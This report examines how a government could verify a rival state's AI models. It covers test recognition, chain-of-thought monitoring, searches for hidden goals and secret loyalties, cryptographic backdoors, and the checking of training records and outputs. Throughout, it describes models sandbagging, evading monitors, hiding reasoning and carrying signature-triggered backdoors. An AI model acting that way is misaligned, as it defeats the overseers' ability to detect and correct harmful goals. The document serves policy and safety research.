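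The safer rule would treat every updated version as a new model that needs its own clearance. One inspection would become a long series, and the inspector would have to confirm each time that the approved version is the one in use. The theorem also applies separately to each version, so the inspector can't conclude anything for certain about the next update from having cleared the last. The procedure is also no longer strictly black-box, because someone has to alter the weights. If the owner applies the update for the inspector, the inspector needs evidence that the owner did so honestly.

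### Models that recognise tests

A test predicts a model's later conduct only if the model would act the same way outside the test. Models can increasingly tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. The project involved the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The researchers collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked several questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a practical need or to measure performance. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

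The study's measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record receives a higher score than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three closed families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model had the highest AUROC. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 to 0.89, although this compares one of its small models with one of its largest. The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-5.4, so these figures do not cover Astra.

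A model that recognises a test may behave well because it expects a grade, or badly because it thks nothing in a simulation has consequences. It may also sandbag, or underperform on purpose. An inspector who sees a model attack a simulated grid therefore can't be sure it would attack a real one, and a refusal is equally hard to interpret. Li and colleagues conclude that results from an easily recognised test are only conditionally valid, and recommend that developers publish recognition scores alongside safety results.

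Their figures measure a model's ability to recognise a test, which it might never use. They asked each model directly whether it was looking at a test, and they treat the answer as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not check. The scores also depended partly on which model had produced a real-use record, which accounted for 11% of the variation. Every judge found that records from Anthropic's Claude models looked more like real use. The real-use records came from public sources and may not resemble any company's actual traffic.

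A model that recognises tests imperfectly is still a serious problem for an inspector. It could avoid detection by misbehaving only when it rated a test as very unlikely. It would miss many opportunities to misbehave, but inspectors would seldom see it do so. An owner could also train a model so that signs of an inspection trigger refusals. Better disguised tests reduce this risk, but the best disguise is material from the owner's real operations, which the owner controls.

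### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can reveal a plan that the final answer conceals, or show that the model suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later said that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught them if it had been running.

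Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list the conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The model must need written reasoning for difficult tasks and must write it in language people can read. The text must reflect the computation that produced the answer. A monitor must be able to recognise harmful plans in the text, and must do better with it than by watching the model's actions alone.

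Several of these conditions have weakened recently. OpenAI reports that Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning, and that its reasoning less often contains incriminating information. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Astra's score for controlling what it writes rose to 60.9%, from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes the system card's finding that, in one test, telling Astra a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Google DeepMind said its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, was harder to monitor than past ones. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) had already reported that the company's safety researchers were preparing for the possible loss of this kind of monitoring.

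A model that can disguise its reasoning may not do so, and some of the evidence is more reassuring. Google DeepMind found that Argon's reasoning was still legible and informative and that, after adjusting for length, Argon could control it no more easily than an earlier Gemini model could control its own. Anthropic's audits keep finding reasoning that does not match what its models do, but Davies and Bearman report that the problem is diminishing in the company's more powerful models. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's alignment tests.

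OpenAI stresses that its most worrying findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which its staff told the model to evade monitoring. In these tests, Astra could sandbag without being detected and sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. The qualification is reasonable for a developer worried about accidents, since nobody at the company intends to give the model such an instruction in normal use. But a rival government has to assume that the owner might, so the adversarial tests, where Astra did worst, matter most to an inspector.

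The owner can also shape the model's reasoning through training. Davies and Bearman warn that developers who penalise particular content in a chain of thought may teach the model to hide its intentions while its behaviour stays the same. They present this as a mistake, but an owner could do it deliberately before an inspection.

To check for any of this, an inspector would need the model's raw reasoning and some details of its design that show whether it can reason without writing its steps down. Davies and Bearman recommend giving both to qualified outsiders. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has received raw reasoning from developers under agreed terms. But developers are reluctant to release it widely, because competitors can train their own models on it. That objection would be stronger if the outsider worked for a rival state.

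## Searching a model for hidden goals

A model that passes every behaviour test may still have a harmful goal, if its owner trained it to act on that goal only in circumstances the inspector never tried. To check for this, the inspector has to search the model itself and, if possible, the records of how the owner made it.

An owner that can retrain its model after the inspectors leave has little reason to hide anything in it. Hiding something is useful only when the other controls work. If inspectors could prevent later changes and confirm that the army runs the approved version, a secret trigger would still let the owner order the grid attack. The rival therefore depends more on the search for hidden goals as a treaty gets better at guarding against later changes.

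Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank planted behaviour by sophistication. They worry least about systematic political bias, because standard tests reveal it fairly easily. A backdoor is harder to find because it shows only when triggered. In the most sophisticated secret loyalties, the model decides for itself when and how to help the party it serves. They think current models lack the awareness and agency for this but may soon have them. Their main concern is an outsider or employee who tampers with a developer's model. A rival government, however, has to suspect the developer itself, which also decides what the inspector sees.

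### What each kind of access adds

An inspector who has the weights can question the model without limits or filters, examine its internal activity, and retrain copies of it. With earlier checkpoints, which are weights saved during training, the inspector can also compare the model before and after a particular stage of training. The training data may contain the examples that taught the model its hidden behaviour.

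*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measured how much some of this access helps. The researchers gave an AI auditor 13 fine-tuned versions of OpenAI models, eight from known attacks and five from harmless training. The auditor examined each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score. The table shows how many of the attacks it caught at a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1% of the audits of harmless models.

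| What the auditor could use | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% |
| The data, both models, and harmful requests adapted to a suspected trigger | 47.7% |
| All tools, including summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

The training data helped the auditor decide what to try. One attacked model gave harmful answers only to requests written in a cipher. The auditor worked out the cipher from three training examples, used it to ask a forbidden question, and decoded the reply.

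The headline figure is fragile because it allows a 1% false alarm rate, which is only one false alarm in the 100 audits of harmless models run with each set of tools. With no false alarms allowed, the full set of tools caught 6.2% of attacks, while the smaller set in the row above caught 45.3%. Egler and colleagues also assume that the model was harmless before fine-tuning, which is reasonable for a company checking a customer's changes to its own model, but a rival government can't assume this.

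### Automated questioning

An AI investigator can question a model at length and follow up on anything odd. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models for *AuditBench* (2026) to test how well this works. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained it not to confess. The investigator questioned a model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

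Using ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0% by having the model continue text outside the usual chat format, from a wide range of openings written by another AI. Ordinary questioning rarely found one hidden behaviour, which was to give researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise. But when a similar tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against confession. A military model might reveal its trigger in the same way, by writing the kind of order it had learned to obey.

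Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned its behaviour from sample conversations and then received training that penalised it for admitting to that behaviour. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A hostile owner would choose that type, or something harder. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the scores don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a harmless model.

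### A model loyal to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested a case closer to the rival's fear. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to serve a particular politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

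The researchers then acted as inspectors with five levels of knowledge. They used five questioning techniques, from direct questions to forcing the first words of the model's answer, and made 30 attempts with each. The table gives the highest rate at which any technique revealed the loyalty.

| What the inspector knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
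| Level 2: models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 3: level 2, plus what activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 4: level 2, plus the politician's name | 10% | 17% | 13% |

At level 5, the inspector knew both the name and the circumstances that activated the behaviour. An automated auditor then brought out the behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of conversations with the three models. But the smallest model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations before it had any loyalty training, so these rates don't distinguish models with loyalty training from those without it very well.

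A rival government starts at roughly level 4, because it already suspects the model of serving the owner's state. A 17% success rate is better than it sounds, because an inspector who keeps asking will soon succeed, provided that someone recognises the answer. Lamerton and Roger checked the answers by hand and knew what to look for. Zero successes in 30 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%.

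However, the loyalty could easily be made harder to detect. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models, with loyalty examples making up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data. These models still acted on the loyalty in 56% to 65% of the relevant conversations, but at level 4 no technique revealed it in more than one attempt out of 30.

An inspector could test every plausible combination of beneficiary and trigger. Lamerton and Roger consider this too expensive even for a moderately broad search, but a government could afford the 200,000 conversations needed to test ten suspected beneficiaries with 1,000 possible triggers, at 20 conversations per pair. However, a trigger of 12 random letters has about 10¹⁷ possibilities, and the inspector would have no reason to try one before another.

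### Reading internal activity

Searching the model's internal activity might avoid the need to guess the trigger. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the reward model, the program that scores answers during RLHF, and challenged four teams to find this hidden aim. The three teams that had the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

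Much of this apparent advantage for white-box examination depended on the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the internal tools that succeeded in the earlier experiments helped auditors trace the model's odd habits back to the data that had produced them. The company therefore repeated the exercise with an AI auditor that had no access to that data.

The new method translates a model's internal activity into English. One copy of the model learns to describe a pattern of activity, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. An auditor with this tool found the hidden aim in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors using other internal tools. The descriptions sometimes include plainly false details, so Anthropic looks for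 recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means.

The same tool partly addresses the problem of models that recognise tests. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the tool's descriptions indicated that Claude suspected a test 16% of the time, although it never said so. In real conversations, the rate was below 1%. An inspector with this tool could at least discount good behaviour that seemed to depend on being watched.

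White-box tools have not beaten careful questioning overall. In AuditBench, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but slightly lowered it on models that had learned through penalties not to confess. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) found black-box methods best in two of three settings and white-box methods best in the third. Many of these black-box methods require more control than a public chat service gives, such as the ability to write the start of the model's answer.

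Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train models to report what they have learned. They fine-tune hundreds of copies of one base model, each with a known behaviour, and then train a single add-on that makes each copy describe its behaviour. An inspector can attach the add-on to another model fine-tuned from the same base and ask that model what is unusual about it.

The add-on succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs. Shenoy and colleagues put the next-best method at 53%, but AuditBench reports 58.0% for its best tool, so the lead may be very small. The add-on did better than other methods on models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform on purpose, which ten detection methods could not reliably identify. With the add-on, 33.0% of these models' answers mentioned deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not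 underperform.

The add-on was less successful at finding the goal behind a behaviour. On a reconstruction of the model from Anthropic's 2025 exercise, it revealed 16 of 52 unusual behaviours, compared with two when the add-on wasn't used, but never the goal that linked them. It also has a high rate of false alarms, because it often makes a model report behaviours that belonged to the copies used in training. An inspector might therefore get a list of suspicious behaviours, including some the model doesn't have, without learning the goal behind them.

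### When the owner supplies the comparison

A bad model is easier to spot next to a good one. In *Poser* (Clymer, Juang and Field, 2024), the researchers made 324 pairs of models that chose actions in role-play scenarios. One model in each pair always behaved well, while the other misbehaved when it was unlikely to be caught. The test allowed only questions that both models answered identically. Adding random noise to the models' internal activity pushed the deceptive one towards bad choices, which identified it in 98% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

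These were toy models answering multiple-choice questions. More importantly for a treaty, the method only picks the worse of two models. An inspector given two bad models would still pick one and might clear the other. The same problem affects any comparison with an earlier checkpoint, because the owner made the checkpoint too.

Shenoy and colleagues tested a similar case. For two hidden behaviours, their add-on produced correct reports in 22% and 26% of answers when the behaviour was new to the fine-tuned model, but in only 8% and 10% when it was already in the base model. An owner that planted a goal early would therefore be harder to catch than one that added it at the end.

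A hostile owner can also prepare the weights for the inspection. Introspection adapters were designed for a company that does the fine-tuning itself, and critics object that an owner could defeat the method by rewriting the weights in a way that leaves the model's answers unchanged. The inspector could avoid relying on the owner's checkpoint by training a reference model from scratch, but would then have to repeat the pretraining, and using the owner's data would bring back anything hidden in it.

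### Screening the training data

Lamerton and Roger found the loyalty more easily in the training data than in the model. They had an AI system rate 100 random conversations from each training set for how concerning they were.

| Share of loyalty examples in the data | Conversations given the highest rating | Of these, loyalty examples |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

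The numbers are tiny, but one genuine find would be enough to start an investigation. The screen's highest rating probably caught fewer than half of the loyalty examples, since a random sample of 100 would contain on average about 12, 6 and 3 of them respectively. Yet these examples were blatant, because they showed an assistant encouraging political violence.

Pretraining data is much harder to screen. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights, and the number needed hardly grew with the size of the model. If an owner hid 250 such documents among a billion, a random sample of one million would miss them all more than three-quarters of the time. An automated filter could check every document, but the owner could write documents that pass it.

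Data can also teach a behaviour without showing it, as when harmless-looking records taught an agent to delete files. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises the same research programme as *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, adds that an attacker can split the material between pretraining and later training so that each part looks innocent. All of this assumes that the inspector has the real data, which the owner would need to prove separately.

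### Backdoors that no search can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two results showing that a search can't succeed even in principle for some models. Both rely on the standard practice in cryptography of treating a problem as secure if no computer could solve it in a feasible time.

The first uses digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, although anyone with the matching public key can check it. The owner adds a check to the model:

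backdoored model(x) = the owner's chosen output, if x carries a valid signature; otherwise, original model(x)

If a general sends a signed order to attack the grid, the model complies. An inspector without the key cannot forge a signature, so cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing one signed order would not help the inspector write another. The construction works with any model, and the proof assumes only that secure signatures exist, which most of internet security also depends on.

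But an inspector who could read the program might notice the signature check. The second result covers such an inspector, but only for certain simple kinds of model. Their training begins by drawing a large set of random numbers, which stay fixed while the computer adjusts only the final layer. A dishonest trainer draws these numbers from a doctored distribution that looks random to anyone without the key, and does everything else honestly. Even with all the weights and the training data, an inspector could not do noticeably better than guess whether the model has a backdoor. For the main construction, this holds if a problem called continuous learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers believe. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on closely related problems.

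Large language models don't work like this, because training adjusts nearly all of their weights. Nobody has proved the second result for them. The first carries over in principle, but a signature check built into a language model could leave traces that white-box tools would find. The theorems therefore don't show that a search of a frontier model must fail, but they do rule out an efficient method for finding every backdoor in every kind of model, unless the cryptographic assumptions are wrong. A rival could reasonably worry that a state with good cryptographers would get closer to an undetectable backdoor than academic researchers have.

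Goldwasser and colleagues also point to a remedy for their second construction, in which the trainer cheats only in choosing the random numbers. If the inspector supplied those numbers, or both sides generated them jointly, and the owner could prove that it had used them, that backdoor would be impossible. Both sides would have to arrange this before training began, so it can't help with a model that already exists.

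### American tests of Chinese models

Governments already examine rivals' models. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so the American testing centre CAISI can run tests that a treaty inspector would have to negotiate for. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with American ones on skills, cost, security and political content.

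In CAISI's security tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. CAISI also tested the models for Communist Party narratives, as it later did with Kimi K2 Thinking.

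None of these measurements could settle whether DeepSeek had hidden a goal in its models, because a model with a secret trigger could have produced the same results. The jailbreak and hijacking tests showed weak safeguards, and obeying whoever plants an instruction is the opposite of loyalty to one party. The political score measured a visible leaning, the kind that Banerjee and Aarne consider easiest to find.

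CAISI could also use the weights it has to try every method described above that needs only a model, and it can keep the files and repeat the search whenever a better tool appears. DeepSeek has published the base model behind R1, so CAISI could compare the model before and after later training. But DeepSeek also supplied that base model, so the comparison could miss a hidden goal already present in it. DeepSeek has not published the training data, which helped auditors most in the experiments. And finding no hidden goal in the downloaded weights would not rule one out in whatever DeepSeek runs on its own servers.

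An inspector who finds a hidden loyalty might still be unable to prove that it was deliberate. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that xAI called this unintended and said it arose from what the model knew about its own origins. A government whose model was found to favour it could give the same explanation.

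### How much a clean search is worth

Finding nothing is good evidence only if the search would probably have found something. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal. Let d be the chance that the search detects a goal that is there, and let the false-alarm rate be 1%. After a clean search, the chance that the model has a hidden goal is

(1 − d) ÷ [(1 − d) + 0.99]

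A search that finds nothing lowers the inspector's suspicion from 50% to 31% at the 56.2% detection rate that Egler and colleagues achieved, and only to 44% at the 22.2% average for the hardest AuditBench models. Detection would have to reach about 95% to lower it to 5%. Both rates may overstate how well an inspector would do, because the researchers who made the test models also built the auditor, and no state was trying to defeat it. Repeating the search helps little if each attempt misses the same things.

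The inspector could get a better estimate of d by testing the search on the owner's own model. A third party would plant hidden goals in some copies, leave others alone, and ask the inspector to tell them apart. This would measure how often the search misses hidden goals and how often it raises false alarms, although the people planting the goals might be less inventive than the owner. The inspector would also need to bring its own AI auditor, because one supplied by the owner could be compromised. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites research in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter.

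Training records that start with the model's random initial weights would narrow down where a goal could be hidden. The two sides could also keep a sealed copy of the weights and search it again every year with newer tools. An owner might get a hidden trigger past the methods of 2026, but it would risk a later method finding it. That risk would matter to the owner only if the sealed copy was the model it actually used.

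## Following one model from training to use

A search for hidden goals, like a test of behaviour, covers one file of weights. To rely on the result, a rival has to know that the same file produces the answers the owner's staff and armed forces receive. An inspector would have to support this identity claim with a chain of evidence from the model's training to its daily use.

| Link | What the inspector gets | What a successful check establishes |
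|---|---|---|
| Training record | The data, code, settings and saved weights of a training run | The declared training produced the final weights |
| Fingerprint | A short code computed from the final weights | Whether any later file is identical to the approved one |
| Evaluation | Test results together with the fingerprint of the tested file | The approved weights produced the results |
| Live checks | A sample of the model's real inputs and outputs | The approved weights produced those outputs |

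Fingerprints are routine technology. The other links exist only as proposals or research prototypes, and no two rival states have tried them on each other.

### Snapshots from the chips

Much of the current work on training records builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way for governments to detect large training runs that break agreed rules, even when the other side employs state hackers. AI chips would save a snapshot of the weights in their memory at random moments and store its fingerprint. The owner would keep a training record that explains every snapshot, and countries would track chips from the factory onwards so that no one could build up a secret stock.

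Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the fingerprints stored on them, and ask the owner for the training run that produced each fingerprint. A snapshot holds at least millions of numbers, so an owner would find it very hard to invent a different run that ends in exactly the same numbers.

Smaller training runs require more inspections because they leave traces on fewer chips. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips, each saving a snapshot every ten days on average. Inspectors would need to examine about 60 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations within a month of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, they would need to examine about 24,300 a year. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor the whole world for runs above 10²⁵ operations, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had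 in 2021.

A realignment would almost certainly go undetected under this system. The fine-tuning run in the earlier example took two hours on one chip, so the chance that the chip saved a snapshot during it is below 1%. If inspectors examine 60 of the 100,000 chips in a year, the chance that the snapshot exists and they find it is about one in 200,000. Shavit acknowledges that fine-tuning of existing models falls outside the framework. But if inspectors did find the snapshot, an owner without a record of it would be breaking the rules, which require one for every snapshot found, however small the run.

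### Checking a record without repeating the training

The surest way to check a training record is to repeat the whole run, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined. Inspectors would instead repeat parts of the run. An inspector can load one of the checkpoints that developers already save, train it on the data the record lists for the next segment, and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

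The two never match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. The inspector therefore accepts a segment if

‖recomputed weights − reported weights‖ ÷ average distance moved in the segment < ε

where the bars stand for distance and ε is a small tolerance. Jia and colleagues devised this method in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. A treaty needs a stronger version. Someone who steals a model doesn't know how it was trained, while an owner cheating on a treaty has the true record to work from and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the original training cost.

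Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added two defences. One stops the owner from choosing a convenient starting point, such as by claiming that the final weights were the random weights it began with. The owner has to compute a seed from the data itself:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

H is a hash function, the d's are the items of training data, and r is a random number that the owner picks. A public procedure turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document changes the seed, and therefore the weights and the order, so an owner can't train on forbidden text and later find a harmless dataset that fits the same checkpoints. The rule should also make it much harder to plant a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers at the start of training, which is how the second construction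 by Goldwasser and colleagues works.

The other defence uses the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorisation of d = average error on unseen text − error on d

Memorisation of a piece of data peaks at the checkpoint right after the model trains on it and then fades. An inspector can look for this pattern by running each checkpoint on about 1% of its data, without any training. Together with the seed check, this takes 1.3% of the computing power of the original run, not counting any re-running of segments.

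Choi and colleagues tried to fool their own tests with forged training records for a small GPT-2 model (124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens). When they joined the start of one run to the end of another, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the data from before it. Fake checkpoints made by blending two real ones did not show normal memorisation either. The tests could also detect segments where the owner had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data.

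Secret additions were harder to find. The memorisation test can't detect them, because the inspector doesn't know which text to try. Re-running the affected segment did reveal the addition, whether it was an extra 50% of the same kind of text or an extra 5% of computer code. But an owner who adds a modest amount of data to a few segments would probably not be caught. Choi and colleagues also say that their method can't detect an inserted backdoor or a small direct edit to the weights, and that it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data as it goes, so nobody can fix the order in advance.

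These gaps are a serious problem for a rival, because developers shape a model's conduct mostly with small datasets and reinforcement learning. A training record is therefore much better evidence of how a model got its capabilities than of how it got its conduct. The study also provides little evidence about large models, since the largest one in it had a billion weights.

### Why the last segment deserves special treatment

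Suppose a fraction f of the segments in a record are false, and the inspector picks k of them at random. If re-running a false segment always exposes it, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This holds for a record of any length, which is why sampling is attractive. But if one segment in a million is false, 10,000 checks have only about a 1% chance of finding one, and the inspector would need about three million checks to reach 95%.

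Realignment is close to the second case. In the earlier example, it used one two-millionth as much computation as pretraining, so an inspector who spread checks evenly over all the computation would almost never check the realignment.

Linking the segments prevents the owner from changing the model between them. Each checkpoint ends one segment and starts the next, and the owner hands over a fingerprint of every checkpoint before the inspector chooses what to check. If the fingerprints at each join have to match, any undeclared training must happen inside a segment, and that segment will fail when the inspector re-runs it.

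The record also has to end in the weights that the owner presents. If the owner trained the refusals away at the very end, the last segment of the record is false. An inspector who always re-runs that segment will catch the change, which random sampling would have missed 99 times out of 100. The owner could make the change earlier, but it would then have to survive all the honestly recorded training that followed. Ordinary fine-tuning takes so little compute that the inspector could re-run every segment of it and use random sampling only for pretraining.

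An edit smaller than the tolerance ε could still go undetected. Saving checkpoints more often towards the end of training would allow a smaller tolerance, because rounding differences would build up over fewer steps between checkpoints.

Even a flawless training record is only evidence of where a file came from, and it can't show what someone later did with a copy. The owner could copy the final weights to a drive, take it to another building, and train away the model's refusals there. The inspector could then re-run every segment of the original record and each one would still match, because the original file hasn't changed. Shavit warns that people can copy weights undetectably.

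### Testing the right file

The fingerprint is the strongest link because changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The owner can also hand over the fingerprint without revealing the weights. Doing so commits the owner to that file before it learns what the inspector will test.

However, a fingerprint can't show whether a change is important or trivial. If the owner compresses the model to save memory, the new file has a new fingerprint and needs its own clearance. An inspector would be right to insist on this clearance, because compression apparently brought censorship back into Perplexity's version of R1.

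The inspector must also fingerprint everything loaded with the weights. An owner could load the approved file, whose fingerprint would still match, and attach a LoRA add-on that makes the model willing to attack the grid. Standing instructions and the software that connects the model to tools can also change its behavior.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how to link test results to a particular model file. A protected part of the chip runs only code that both sides have approved, and the inspector checks that the weights and code there match those used in training or deployment. According to the 2024 report, minimal versions of this would probably be available soon, but existing chips were probably not secure enough against a determined state. The report also describes the science of evaluation as too immature to establish many of the properties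 that governments would care about.

If all of this works, the inspector knows which file passed the test. The owner could still load a different one later, so someone has to check the model while it is in use.

### Proving where an output came from

In principle, the owner could use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to convince an inspector that weights with a certain fingerprint produced a certain output, without showing the weights. But these proofs are very slow to produce. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites one system that needs 2,646 seconds per token for a Llama model with 7 billion weights. Another system, zkLLM, needs 803 seconds of proving for each pass through a model with 13 billion weights. The paper repeats an estimate that zkLLM would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, plus 23 days of preparation.

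*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the same 803 seconds but reaches a much lower estimate. The 18-day estimate assumes a separate proof for each token, since a model writes them one at a time. But a single pass can process the whole answer once it is finished, so one proof of about 13 minutes covers 2,048 tokens. An inspector checks answers after the fact, so the lower figure seems more relevant here.

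On this basis, Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. If the owner sets aside 100 chips for proofs, those chips can check about 11,000 requests a day. If no proof fails, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules.

That is a remarkable result for 0.05% of the fleet, but 0.028% of 17 billion requests is almost five million, and planning the attack on the power grid would take far fewer. The calculation also assumes a small model. For one 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take only ten times as much computation, but that estimate extends a trend well beyond the models on which anyone has measured it. The proofs also use whole numbers while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the output in the proof can differ slightly from the real one.

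### Re-running sampled outputs

A less demanding method is to load the approved weights on a computer that the inspector trusts and repeat a sample of the owner's work. Rounding is again the obstacle. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, researchers sent the same prompt to the same model 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, allows for this. To choose the next token, a language model gives every candidate a score. The software adds random noise and picks the candidate with the highest total:

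total for token i = scoreᵢ + T × noiseᵢ

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. The noise comes from a seed, so an inspector who knows the seed can reproduce it exactly. The inspector runs the finished text through the approved model and, at each position, measures how far the total for the owner's token falls below the highest total. The gap is zero if the owner's token has the highest total, and usually tiny if rounding changed which of two nearly equal totals was higher. Larger or more frequent gaps suggest that the owner did not use the approved model and settings.

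In tests on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the owner was honest. The method detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly from 300 tokens, a few paragraphs of text. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the honest comparison runs came from different types of chip, the basic method could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on the largest model. Checking takes less computing time than generating, because a model can process a finished text three to five times faster than it can write one.

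Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version that compares compressed records of the model's internal activity. It needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression, but it has a loophole that matters greatly to a rival. The owner could have an altered model write the attack plan, run the finished plan through the approved model, and submit the record of that run, which would pass perfectly. Comparing the tokens closes the loophole, because the approved model with that seed would have produced different words.

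None of these experiments tried to detect a retrained model. Compression slightly changes every calculation, whereas a model retrained not to refuse may answer ordinary requests almost exactly as before and differ sharply only on harmful ones. A model with a secret trigger could match the approved one on every request that lacks the trigger. The inspector would then detect the change only if the sample happened to include some of the few requests where the models differ, which is again the problem of sampling rare events.

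Inspectors would also have to deal with false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated their method at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, an inspector who tested 1,000 honest batches a day would get about ten false alarms, and no government could treat each one as a treaty breach. Inspectors could recheck suspicious batches with a longer sample. Cankaya thinks exact repetition is possible if the owner logs its hardware, its software and the number of requests the chips processed together. Exact repetition would make any mismatch harder to explain away.

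### RAND's six layers

All these live checks assume that the owner submits everything its machines produce. An owner could run the approved model for the inspector and keep the altered model's answers out of the log. The RAND paper by Baker and colleagues therefore proposes six layers of monitoring so that inspectors can both check that declared activity follows the rules and look for undeclared large-scale activity.

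| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips log traces of their own activity | States may not trust the suppliers, and may have to replace older chips |
| Network taps | Devices intercept the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use and the like, and inspectors check that the declared work accounts for the total | Technical problems remain unsolved, and the analysis needs separate trusted computers |
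| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely and have reasons to do so | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie without being caught |
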